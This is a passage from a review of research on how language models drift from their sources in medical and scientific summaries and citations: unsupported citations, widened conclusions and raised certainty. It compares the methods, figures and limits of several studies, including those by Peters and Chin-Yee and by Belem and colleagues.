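In an earlier study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the first models to offer citations cited sources poorly in medical answers. They built a tool called SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and asks a language model whether the sources support each one. They tested seven models with it, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

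Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

Doctors also assessed a sample, and their judgements supported the results. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the judge in an earlier version of the tool agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the judge, but it also means that doctors disagree about what counts as support. They seem likely to disagree on borderline cases, such as a missing "may". SourceCheckup can't show whether they do, because it records a wrong dose and a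 missing hedge in the same way.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested a setting where drift ought to be common, since the sources were abstracts of medical papers. They built their own system rather than auditing a commercial product. It searched the PubMed database for abstracts and prompted four language models to answer 500 biomedical questions with citations. An entailment model then checked each sentence against the abstract it cited.

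When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27% to 41% of these pairs passed, and the rate fell as the number of abstracts rose towards 15. When Ma and colleagues gave the models the abstracts already known to be relevant to each question, the answers improved but the citations were not much better. This suggests that many of the errors arise while the model is writing, and that poor search results are not the main problem.

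The low pass rates may partly reflect the method. A sentence that combines findings from two abstracts could fail when checked against each one separately, even if the two together support it. An entailment model also can't easily distinguish drift from invention, because a source often neither entails nor contradicts claims of either kind.

### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search the web in several rounds and write a long report with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine systems, several of them deep-research agents and the rest ordinary AI search engines. They asked each system 303 questions. Of these, 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and 168 were debate questions, many of them slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

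The method uses two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid shows which sources each statement cites. For the second, GPT-5 reads every source and marks which statements it supports. *Citation accuracy* is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second, so it is close to citation precision. A statement is unsupported if its row in the second grid is empty, meaning that no listed source supports it, cited or not.

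In the example about evening walks, two of the five citations are accurate and two of the four statements are unsupported. DeepTRACE also measures *citation thoroughness*. Each mark in the second grid shows that a source supports a statement, and thoroughness is the share of those marks with a matching citation in the answer. The abstract supports two statements and the answer cites it for both, so thoroughness would be 1.0 even though the answer also includes the causal claim and the advice.

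For debate questions there are two further measures. An answer is *one-sided* if it lacks either statements for the position in the question or statements against it. It is *overconfident* if it is one-sided and GPT-5 also gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. The agents' results in August 2025 were:

| Agent | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
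| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 63.1% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 had a far lower rate of unsupported statements than the rest, at 12.5%, but its reports were very long. They averaged 142 statements each, so a typical report still contained around 15 unsupported statements.

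The figures at the bottom of the table need some caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the table's finding that its sources supported almost none of the statements checked. That finding covers only statements that GPT-5 considered relevant to the question, fewer than a quarter of Perplexity's total, so the accurate citations may mostly belong to the other statements. GPT-5's verdicts on support also had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators' verdicts, and companies have since replaced most of these systems.

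Overconfidence doesn't measure drift, because it describes the tone of an answer without comparing it with the sources. An answer that faithfully repeated one very confident web page would count as overconfident, while one that changed "may" to "is" throughout would not, provided that it mentioned a point on the other side. Overconfidence also differs from one-sidedness, since almost all of Copilot's answers were one-sided but none was overconfident.

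A report can represent every page it cites correctly and still mislead by being one-sided, if the agent gathered only pages that support the view implied in the question. Checking individual citations would not reveal this problem, which doesn't arise when summarizing a single document.

### When the cited page is real

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Early language models often cited sources that did not exist.

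Some specialist tools now do well at citing real sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. They could not confirm that any was fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. General search tools have done worse with news. Columbia Journalism Review compared eight of them in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* and judged all eight bad at citing news.

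Better links are welcome, but they remove a warning sign. When a claim is invented, its citation often leads to a missing page or one that doesn't mention the subject. But the citation for "Evening walks make older adults sleep longer" might lead to a real study of evening walks in older adults, with a figure for the extra sleep. A reader who only wanted to know whether the citation was genuine would stop there, without checking whether the study supports the claim.

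The reader would have to find the right sentence, notice the word "may" and work out that a study of this design can't show cause to catch the drift. Nothing on the page would prompt this check, because the abstract has no statement that walking fails to improve sleep. The citation also covers the whole sentence, so a reader can't tell from the link that "older adults" and "sleep" came from the study but "make" didn't.

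Most people won't open the cited page. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI overview clicked on fewer links and rarely checked the overview against its sources. They also cite evidence that people trust a model's answers more when the answers include citations. A relevant citation can therefore make an overstated sentence more convincing to readers who never open the source.

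The citation may not show where the sentence came from. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the doctors' marking criteria and found no relationship between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others.

One explanation they offer is that the system writes an answer first and then looks for pages that match it. They could not test this, but if it is right, we should expect drift, because a page can share a sentence's topic and most of its words while expressing less certainty.

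A system that chooses its own sources can also cite one that has already drifted from the evidence. If it cites a health page instead of the study, and the page presents the benefit of evening walks as a fact, the system's overstated sentence is attributable to its source. Citation recall and precision can then both be perfect.

Agnoli and colleagues found that, compared with the top five ordinary search results, overviews cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often and academic and government sites less often. The pages differed little in quality, but the researchers did not examine whether the commercial pages overstated the research behind them. If a page does overstate the research, checking an answer against that page will not reveal the overstatement.

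## Widened claims need their own measure: scope, tense and advice

A clinical trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. In their conclusion, the researchers specified two weekly doses and a period of 26 weeks, and added that the drug had no effect on body mass index. When Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model summarised the abstract, it called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease.

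Someone checking that sentence would find the drug, the patients and the benefit in the abstract, and might well mark it as supported. But a doctor who read only the summary would not learn that the result covered half a year, that the comparison was with a placebo, or that body mass index stayed the same. The sentence misleads because it leaves out these limits, even though the model invented no drug or figure.

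Cases like this are the main reason to measure drift separately. People can agree more easily on whether a sentence is in the past tense, gives a quantity or recommends an action than on whether a source supports it. Comparing these features in the source and the summary also shows which way the wording moved, which a support score cannot show.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives over-generalisation its own category. The instructions for its test texts call for claims limited to a region, a period or a group of clients. In one example, use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in a single quarter. A careless summary might include only the 12% rise.

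The largest study of the problem is the one by Peters and Chin-Yee, which is also the source of the dulaglutide example.

### How the coding works

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 research abstracts, the 25 most recent from each of eight leading journals, counting back from December 2023. Half came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from broader ones such as *Nature*. They also collected 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals.

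Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles. Four of the models were widely used when the study began in January 2024. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six, which were newer, in March 2025. All six summarised the 100 medical abstracts but not the other 100, and two of them, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, also summarised the full articles. The study used three prompts. The simple prompt asked for a summary, the step-by-step prompt told the model to "take a deep breath" and work through the problem, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

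Two experts then read the result claims in every text and looked for three features. The examples below are from the study, with the originals shortened.

| Feature | Original abstract | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic statement | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin resulted in more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | LLaMA 3.3: enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. |
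| Present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats. | ChatGPT-3.5: coffee "does not significantly increase" them. |
| Action-guiding: a claim that recommends something | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already have heart disease. | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients. |

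A text counted as *generalised* if its result claims had at least one of these features, and as *restricted* if they had none. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is higher than people usually reach when judging whether a source supports a claim.

That agreement depends on a narrow measure. Hedges do not affect the coding, so a summary that changes "may be linked" to "is linked" scores the same as one that keeps the "may". The coding also misses claims that widen without changing tense. "Use of digital advisory tools rose 12%" no longer specifies the region or the clients, but it would count as restricted because it is still in the past tense.

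### Two ways to count

Peters and Chin-Yee report two figures for each model:

overall overgeneralisations = generalised summaries − generalised originals

specific overgeneralisations = generalised summaries whose own original was restricted

The overall figure is a net change. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o turned 48 restricted medical abstracts into generalised summaries and 3 generalised abstracts into restricted summaries, so its specific figure is 48 and its overall figure is 45.

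Neither figure can rise when the original is already generalised. The invented evening-walk abstract ends with "Walking may be linked to longer sleep", which would count as generalised because it is in the present tense and has no quantity. A summary with advice for older adults to walk after dinner would therefore add nothing to either figure. If the abstract lacked that sentence, the same summary would count in both.

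This limit also affects the real results. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalised, so a model's summary of them could not score worse than the source. Only 20 of these came from the medical journals, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from the broader journals.

### How often models widened conclusions

Across all ten models, summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the original abstracts did. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The models' overall figures for the 100 medical abstracts differed greatly.

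| Model | Group | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 31 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 14 | 17 | 26 |
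| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | Older | −1 | – | – |

The three worst newer models, LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, had figures between 26 and 73. These figures slightly understate the problem, because only 80 of the abstracts were restricted. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 widened 73 of those 80, or 91%.

Odds ratios can make differences sound larger than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39 for generalised conclusions in LLaMA 3.3's summaries compared with the abstracts. With the simple prompt, 89 of its 100 summaries contained a generalised conclusion, against 20 of the abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

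They conclude that newer models tend to do worse. This is clearly true of LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o, but not of ChatGPT-4.5, which they acknowledge as an exception. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek also did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

Claude's good reputation also needs a qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts, while six of the other seven models did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure of 20 is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21, and their p-values of 0.064 and 0.047 fall just either side of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Peters and Chin-Yee set a stricter cut-off of 0.025 for this analysis, which neither model meets. Claude's figures with the simple prompt also rose with each version, from −1 to 11 to 20.

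Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, but only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0, and many chat websites do not let people change it. The accuracy prompt was meant to reduce generalised conclusions but nearly doubled their odds compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26), though the interval ranges from a slight increase to a tripling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its number of generalised conclusions fell from 11 to 4 with the accuracy prompt.

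Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

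That figure combines very different results. Peters and Chin-Yee's coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so a different mix of models would have produced a different average. Peters and Chin-Yee also caution that experts writing for doctors may be more careful than other science writers, such as university press officers.

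News coverage of the study widened its findings too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts used 600 summaries and no Llama model. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's own university, Utrecht, opened by claiming that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had measured whether conclusions were broader than those in the original, not whether they were inaccurate.

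### Few summaries turned findings into advice

The older models rarely turned findings into advice, according to a breakdown by type that Peters and Chin-Yee published. The study's headline figures hide this because they combine all three features. The table gives the number of summaries out of 200. "All" is the specific figure defined above.

| Model and prompt | All | To generic | To present tense | To advice | Advice removed |
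| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 23 | 31 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple | 41 | 51 | 41 | 5 | 7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 43 | 53 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 2, simple | 10 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step | 23 | 31 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step | 39 | 41 | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 33 | 31 | 33 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 47 | 47 | 47 | 10 | 8 |

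Between 0.5% and 5% of summaries added advice that the abstract did not contain. In six of the eight rows, more summaries dropped advice that the researchers had given than added new advice. The reverse was true only with the accuracy prompt. Over all eight rows, 40 summaries added advice and 58 dropped it.

Even the count of 40 may be too high. In one published example, researchers reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", and the coders classified this as a shift to advice. DeepSeek's wording is stronger than the original, but it is not a recommendation to have the procedure. The change in the Mediterranean diet example is also smaller than it first seems, because the researchers had already said that their results supported using the diet.

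The article gives only totals for the six newer models, so it doesn't show whether they added advice more often. The prompts also asked only for summaries, so these counts are a poor guide to how a chatbot responds when someone asks for advice, such as whether to take a drug.

The counts for the three kinds of widening do not add up to the total. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with the simple prompt, they sum to 57, but the total is 23. This is partly because one sentence can widen a claim in more than one way. For example, "Walking helps older adults sleep" would count as both a generic and a move to the present tense if the original had described only what happened in the study.

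That doesn't explain how the generic count alone, at 31, can be higher than the total. The type counts probably include summaries of abstracts that were already generalised. For example, if an abstract states that "most patients benefit" and a summary changes this to "patients benefit", the generic count rises by one. The total stays the same because the abstract was in the present tense and so already counted as generalised.

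The total also equals the present-tense count in every row. Peters and Chin-Yee don't comment on this, but it probably follows from their definitions. A generic is a present-tense claim by definition, and sentences with "should" normally refer to the present too. If so, any text with either of these features also has a present-tense result claim, so the two features never add to the total.

For the older models, then, the headline figure is in effect a count of summaries that reported a result in the present tense when the abstract reported none that way. One remedy Peters and Chin-Yee suggest is for developers to add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. A model that followed it could bring its score close to zero and still write "Walking after dinner made older adults sleep longer", a causal claim that the evening-walk study does not support.

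### Whether tense is only a matter of style

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that much of what the study counts as error is ordinary summary writing. Abstracts in elite journals are compressed and cautious, while the discussion section of the same paper often goes much further. In Grawitch's view, readers expect some interpretation in a summary, and the study has no principled way to separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

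Some of the published examples support this view. Researchers had written that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cases of obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that the study "concluded that bariatric surgery is associated" with fewer of these cancers in adults with obesity. It kept the population and the comparison, attributed the finding to the study and didn't claim that surgery caused the difference. This summary seems unlikely to mislead anyone, but it and the one about dulaglutide each count as one overgeneralisation. The objection is stronger because the total matches the present-tense count, since a change of tense is enough to include a summary in the headline figure.

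Peters and Chin-Yee reply that the original text is the baseline, so they assessed only whether the models had added broader conclusions, not whether those conclusions were warranted. The original researchers may have chosen the past tense because they lacked the evidence for anything wider, and a model that has read only the abstract has no basis for broadening the claim. This is a good answer to the objection that a broader claim might be true, but a weaker one to the objection that "is" and "was" often mean the same thing to readers. Whether they do depends on the readers, and *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently.

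Grawitch's point about abstracts is easier to test. If abstracts were unusually cautious, models should look better when their summaries are compared with full articles. They did not look better, and summaries of full articles had 6.72 times the articles' odds of being counted as generalised. If the coders read the discussion sections, those sections cannot have been full of present-tense claims, because nearly every article would then have counted as generalised. The *Journal Watch* writers also show that a summary can interpret a study for readers without widening its claims much.

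For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Grawitch's description may fit the social sciences, which he singles out as a field where discussions go well beyond the data, but it seems wrong for medicine, where most of the study's evidence comes from. The comparison is indirect because Thelwall measured the strength of claims, not their tense or scope.

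The objection therefore holds for some individual cases, and it shows that changes of tense are not all equally serious. But it doesn't explain the overall pattern. If summaries had to be written this way, Claude 2 would not have matched the abstracts while LLaMA 3.3 widened nearly all of them.

### Evidence from newer models

Companies have since replaced all ten models, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, though he notes that this is only an anecdote.

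Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts prohibited information from outside the trial record, and the temperature was 0. One annotator scored a sample of 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for fully faithful. The lowest average, 1.55, was for claims that went beyond the trial data. So a low temperature and a strict prompt did not prevent such claims, though the sample was small and this score covers invented claims as well as widened findings.

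The closest thing to a test of 2026 models is by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied long reports based on many sources, and looked for conclusions that had some support but were stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. They call this *smoothing*. Their method doesn't depend on grammar:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions.
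2. One agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. The program groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
4. A judge model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading.

For the claim "Evening walks make older adults sleep longer", the second agent should return the word "may" and the fact that participants reported their own sleep. A support check that looked only at the 18 extra minutes might have passed the claim.

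On ResearcherBench, a set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The ranking is very different from the one in 2025, when Claude did best, but so is the task. The judge is also fairly strict. In a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more, so the true rates are probably lower.

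When Singha Roy and colleagues told the agents to match their claims to the strength of the evidence, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 44%. This doesn't refute the earlier finding that an accuracy prompt made results worse, because their instruction was more specific than a request to avoid inaccuracies and they measured something else.

Three patterns recur in the agents' reports. The first is *scope expansion*, where an agent states a result without the limits of the setup that produced it. For example, one report stated that a family of AI models needs far fewer parameters than its rivals, when the evidence showed savings only in some comparisons. The second is combining findings that nobody has tested together. The third is using conclusive wording such as "definitively proves". The scores don't separate these patterns, so they don't show how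 often the agents widened a claim and how often they only made it sound more certain.

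## Measuring changes in certainty and causal strength

The coding by Peters and Chin-Yee does not measure hedges or causal wording, so a summary can pass it and still sound more certain than its source. Other researchers have measured certainty and causal strength directly, at first to study how press officers and journalists report science.

### A ladder of causal claims

One scale ranks claims by how strongly they assert that one thing causes another. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) used a four-level version. The examples in the table are invented.

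| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No relationship | Walking after dinner is not linked to sleep. |
| 1 | Correlation | Walking after dinner is linked to longer sleep. |
| 2 | Conditional causation | Walking after dinner may lengthen sleep. |
| 3 | Causation | Walking after dinner lengthens sleep. |

A press release exaggerates a finding if its main claim is at a higher level than the abstract's, and downplays it if the level is lower. Wright and Augenstein collected 663 pairs of abstracts and press releases that experts had already labelled. The press release exaggerated the finding in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched the abstract's level in 406.

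They then trained small language models to give the same verdicts. The best reached an average F1 score of 61 out of 100 across the three verdicts. The models had most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim ("lengthens") and the other a conditional one ("may lengthen").

The ladder doesn't capture some kinds of drift. "May be linked" and "is linked" are both correlational, so dropping "may" leaves a claim on level 1. The ladder also has no level for advice, so it can't measure a shift from a finding to a recommendation.

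### Rating how sure a sentence sounds

Counting hedges, the obvious way to measure certainty, works only moderately well. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at only 0.55. One problem is that a sentence can express doubt without any of the usual words. One of their examples expresses doubt by calling for more studies to find out if a link is causal, yet it has no hedge from their list.

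Pei and Jurgens also recorded which of six aspects of each finding were certain or uncertain: numbers, the extent of an effect, probability, conditions, the researchers' own framing, and suggestions about what to do. Doubt about probability or a suggestion made the whole sentence sound much less certain, while doubt about a number made little difference. This suggests that "may" weakens the claim about evening walks much more than "about 18 minutes" does.

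They then trained a small language model to predict the overall ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the annotators' ratings, and 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

An estimator like this scores one text at a time, so measuring drift means scoring the source and the summary separately and subtracting. Belem and colleagues tested the older estimators on scientific findings that language models had rewritten to sound more or less certain. The estimators usually detected the decreases in certainty but often missed the increases, which matter most here. For example, one estimator gave a sentence with the word "suggested" a certainty of 0.997 out of 1, leaving almost no room for an increase, and gave a version with "strongly support" 0.999.

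### Comparing two texts blind

Belem and colleagues therefore compare the two texts directly. They start from a simple definition, in which *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1:

certainty difference = *c*(output) − *c*(source)

A positive difference means the output sounds more certain than its source. The *distortion rate* is the share of outputs with a nonzero difference. It is the sum of the upward rate (the share with a positive difference) and the downward rate (the share with a negative one).

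In practice, a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the certainty of the two texts without calculating *c*. It sees them as "Text A" and "Text B" and isn't told which is the source. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each, then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

Judges can favour a text because of its position, so the model compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it rates the same text as more certain both times but with different strength, the weaker verdict counts. If it picks a different text each time, the pair counts as unchanged. Scores run from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the output is clearly more certain).

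Here is how that might work for four rewrites of "Walking may be linked to longer sleep", with invented verdicts.

| Rewrite | Verdict when the source is A | Verdict when the rewrite is A | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking makes people sleep longer. | Clearly B | Clearly A | 2 |
| Walking is linked to longer sleep. | Clearly B | Slightly A | 1 |
| Walking might be associated with longer sleep. | Slightly A | Slightly A | 0 |
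| There are faint hints that walking may be linked to longer sleep. | Slightly A | Slightly B | −1 |

The distortion rate is 75% (50% upward and 25% downward). The third row scores 0 because the judge chose whichever text came first. The rate counts the causal claim in the first row and the small change in the last row equally.

The judge also rates only confidence. "Walking may lengthen sleep" is about as tentative as the source, so it would probably score 0, even though it is one level higher on the causal ladder. The two measures therefore detect different edits. Belem and colleagues tested their scale only on pairs that express the same claim, so it isn't suited to judging "Older adults should walk after dinner" either.

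To validate the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, they asked people to compare 240 pairs in the same way. After exclusions, 129 annotators remained, each of whom judged 20 pairs. The annotators agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average, while a typical annotator's scores correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the group's view better than one randomly chosen person does, but this is a weak test because the annotators agreed so little.

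Another test used pairs in which the direction of change was known. An earlier version of the judge, with only three possible answers, recognised 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. But it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, 9 of them upward and 4 downward. If the final judge makes similar mistakes, even a model that preserved certainty perfectly could have a measured distortion rate of about 13% and appear to overstate certainty more often than understate it.

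### How often models changed the certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 scientific findings, each a single sentence, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained hedges. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The first four columns give distortion rates. The last two give the number of times the model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

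| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
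| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often for scientific findings, and Llama's errors on X-rays usually understated certainty.

Most of the changes in certainty were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases. Using one of the older estimators instead of the judge gave rates of 29% to 42% for the same task, so the tendency to overstate is better established than any particular rate.

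Some of the extra distortion in news rewriting probably comes from the request itself. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find". One original sentence reported "evidence" that growth factors could make amputation wounds regenerate. In Claude's rewrite, scientists had "discovered" this. A user who asks for newspaper style might expect some of these changes.

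When Belem and colleagues applied the judge to the news stories people had written about these findings, the distortion rate was 23.9%, well below every model's. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had different instructions and may have known more about the studies.

When Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of the least and most certain findings, four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain ones and lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain. Hedged sentences have more room to become firmer, but because the two groups were the same size, a surplus of hedged sentences doesn't fully explain why increases were more common. Models also sometimes strengthened sentences that were already firm. Where researchers had written that they "show" a meal had a lasting effect, Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it.

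The other explanation is that shortening a sentence tends to remove its hedges. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound surer. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about half of them.

### Repeated rewriting, larger models and whole documents

Text often passes through a model more than once, for example when someone summarises a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings happened in the first round.

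For X-ray reports, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of sentences after one round and in 40% after five, while the share of sentences with lowered certainty hardly changed for any model. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", though no single step looks like a serious error. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific findings, so they had more hedges to lose, but this may not explain the difference between the two.

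Larger models did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, the share of rewrites that changed the certainty fell within the Claude family from 75% for Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 changed it slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano, at 46% against 44%. These totals include both increases and decreases in certainty. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15% of its rewrites, so it must have lowered it in about 31%. For anyone worried mainly about overstated findings, it is a better choice than a model that changes certainty equally often but raises it more than it lowers it.

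GPT-5.4 mini, which was also the judge, had the lowest rate in both tasks that Belem and colleagues used to compare model sizes. It may have favored its own outputs, but an older estimator unrelated to GPT ranked the models in its family in the same order.

The sentence tests resemble paraphrasing more than ordinary summarising, so the researchers also had the models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in the output to those in the abstract, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a much larger imbalance than in the single-sentence tests. For whole X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed.

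These results are less reliable because nobody has checked the matching step against human judgements on abstracts. The matching step also can't detect a caveat that the summary omits entirely. If a summary of the evening-walk abstract gave the 18 minutes but left out the sentence with "may", the judge would have no matching claim to compare.

### Less randomness and stricter instructions

In the tests on scientific findings, setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always chooses the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes were upward. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that generalised conclusions were less common at temperature 0. They measured something else in older models, but the results conflict, so a low temperature is not a dependable remedy for drift.

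Belem and colleagues also added three instructions to the prompts, one after another, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the models' tendency to raise certainty. With it, they lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, so the average difference in certainty would have been close to zero. Yet around 40% of the rewrites were still firmer or weaker than their sources. The average would hide these changes, even though each one matters to the patient whose X-ray report lost or gained a "possibly".

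### Scoring a claim against its own paper

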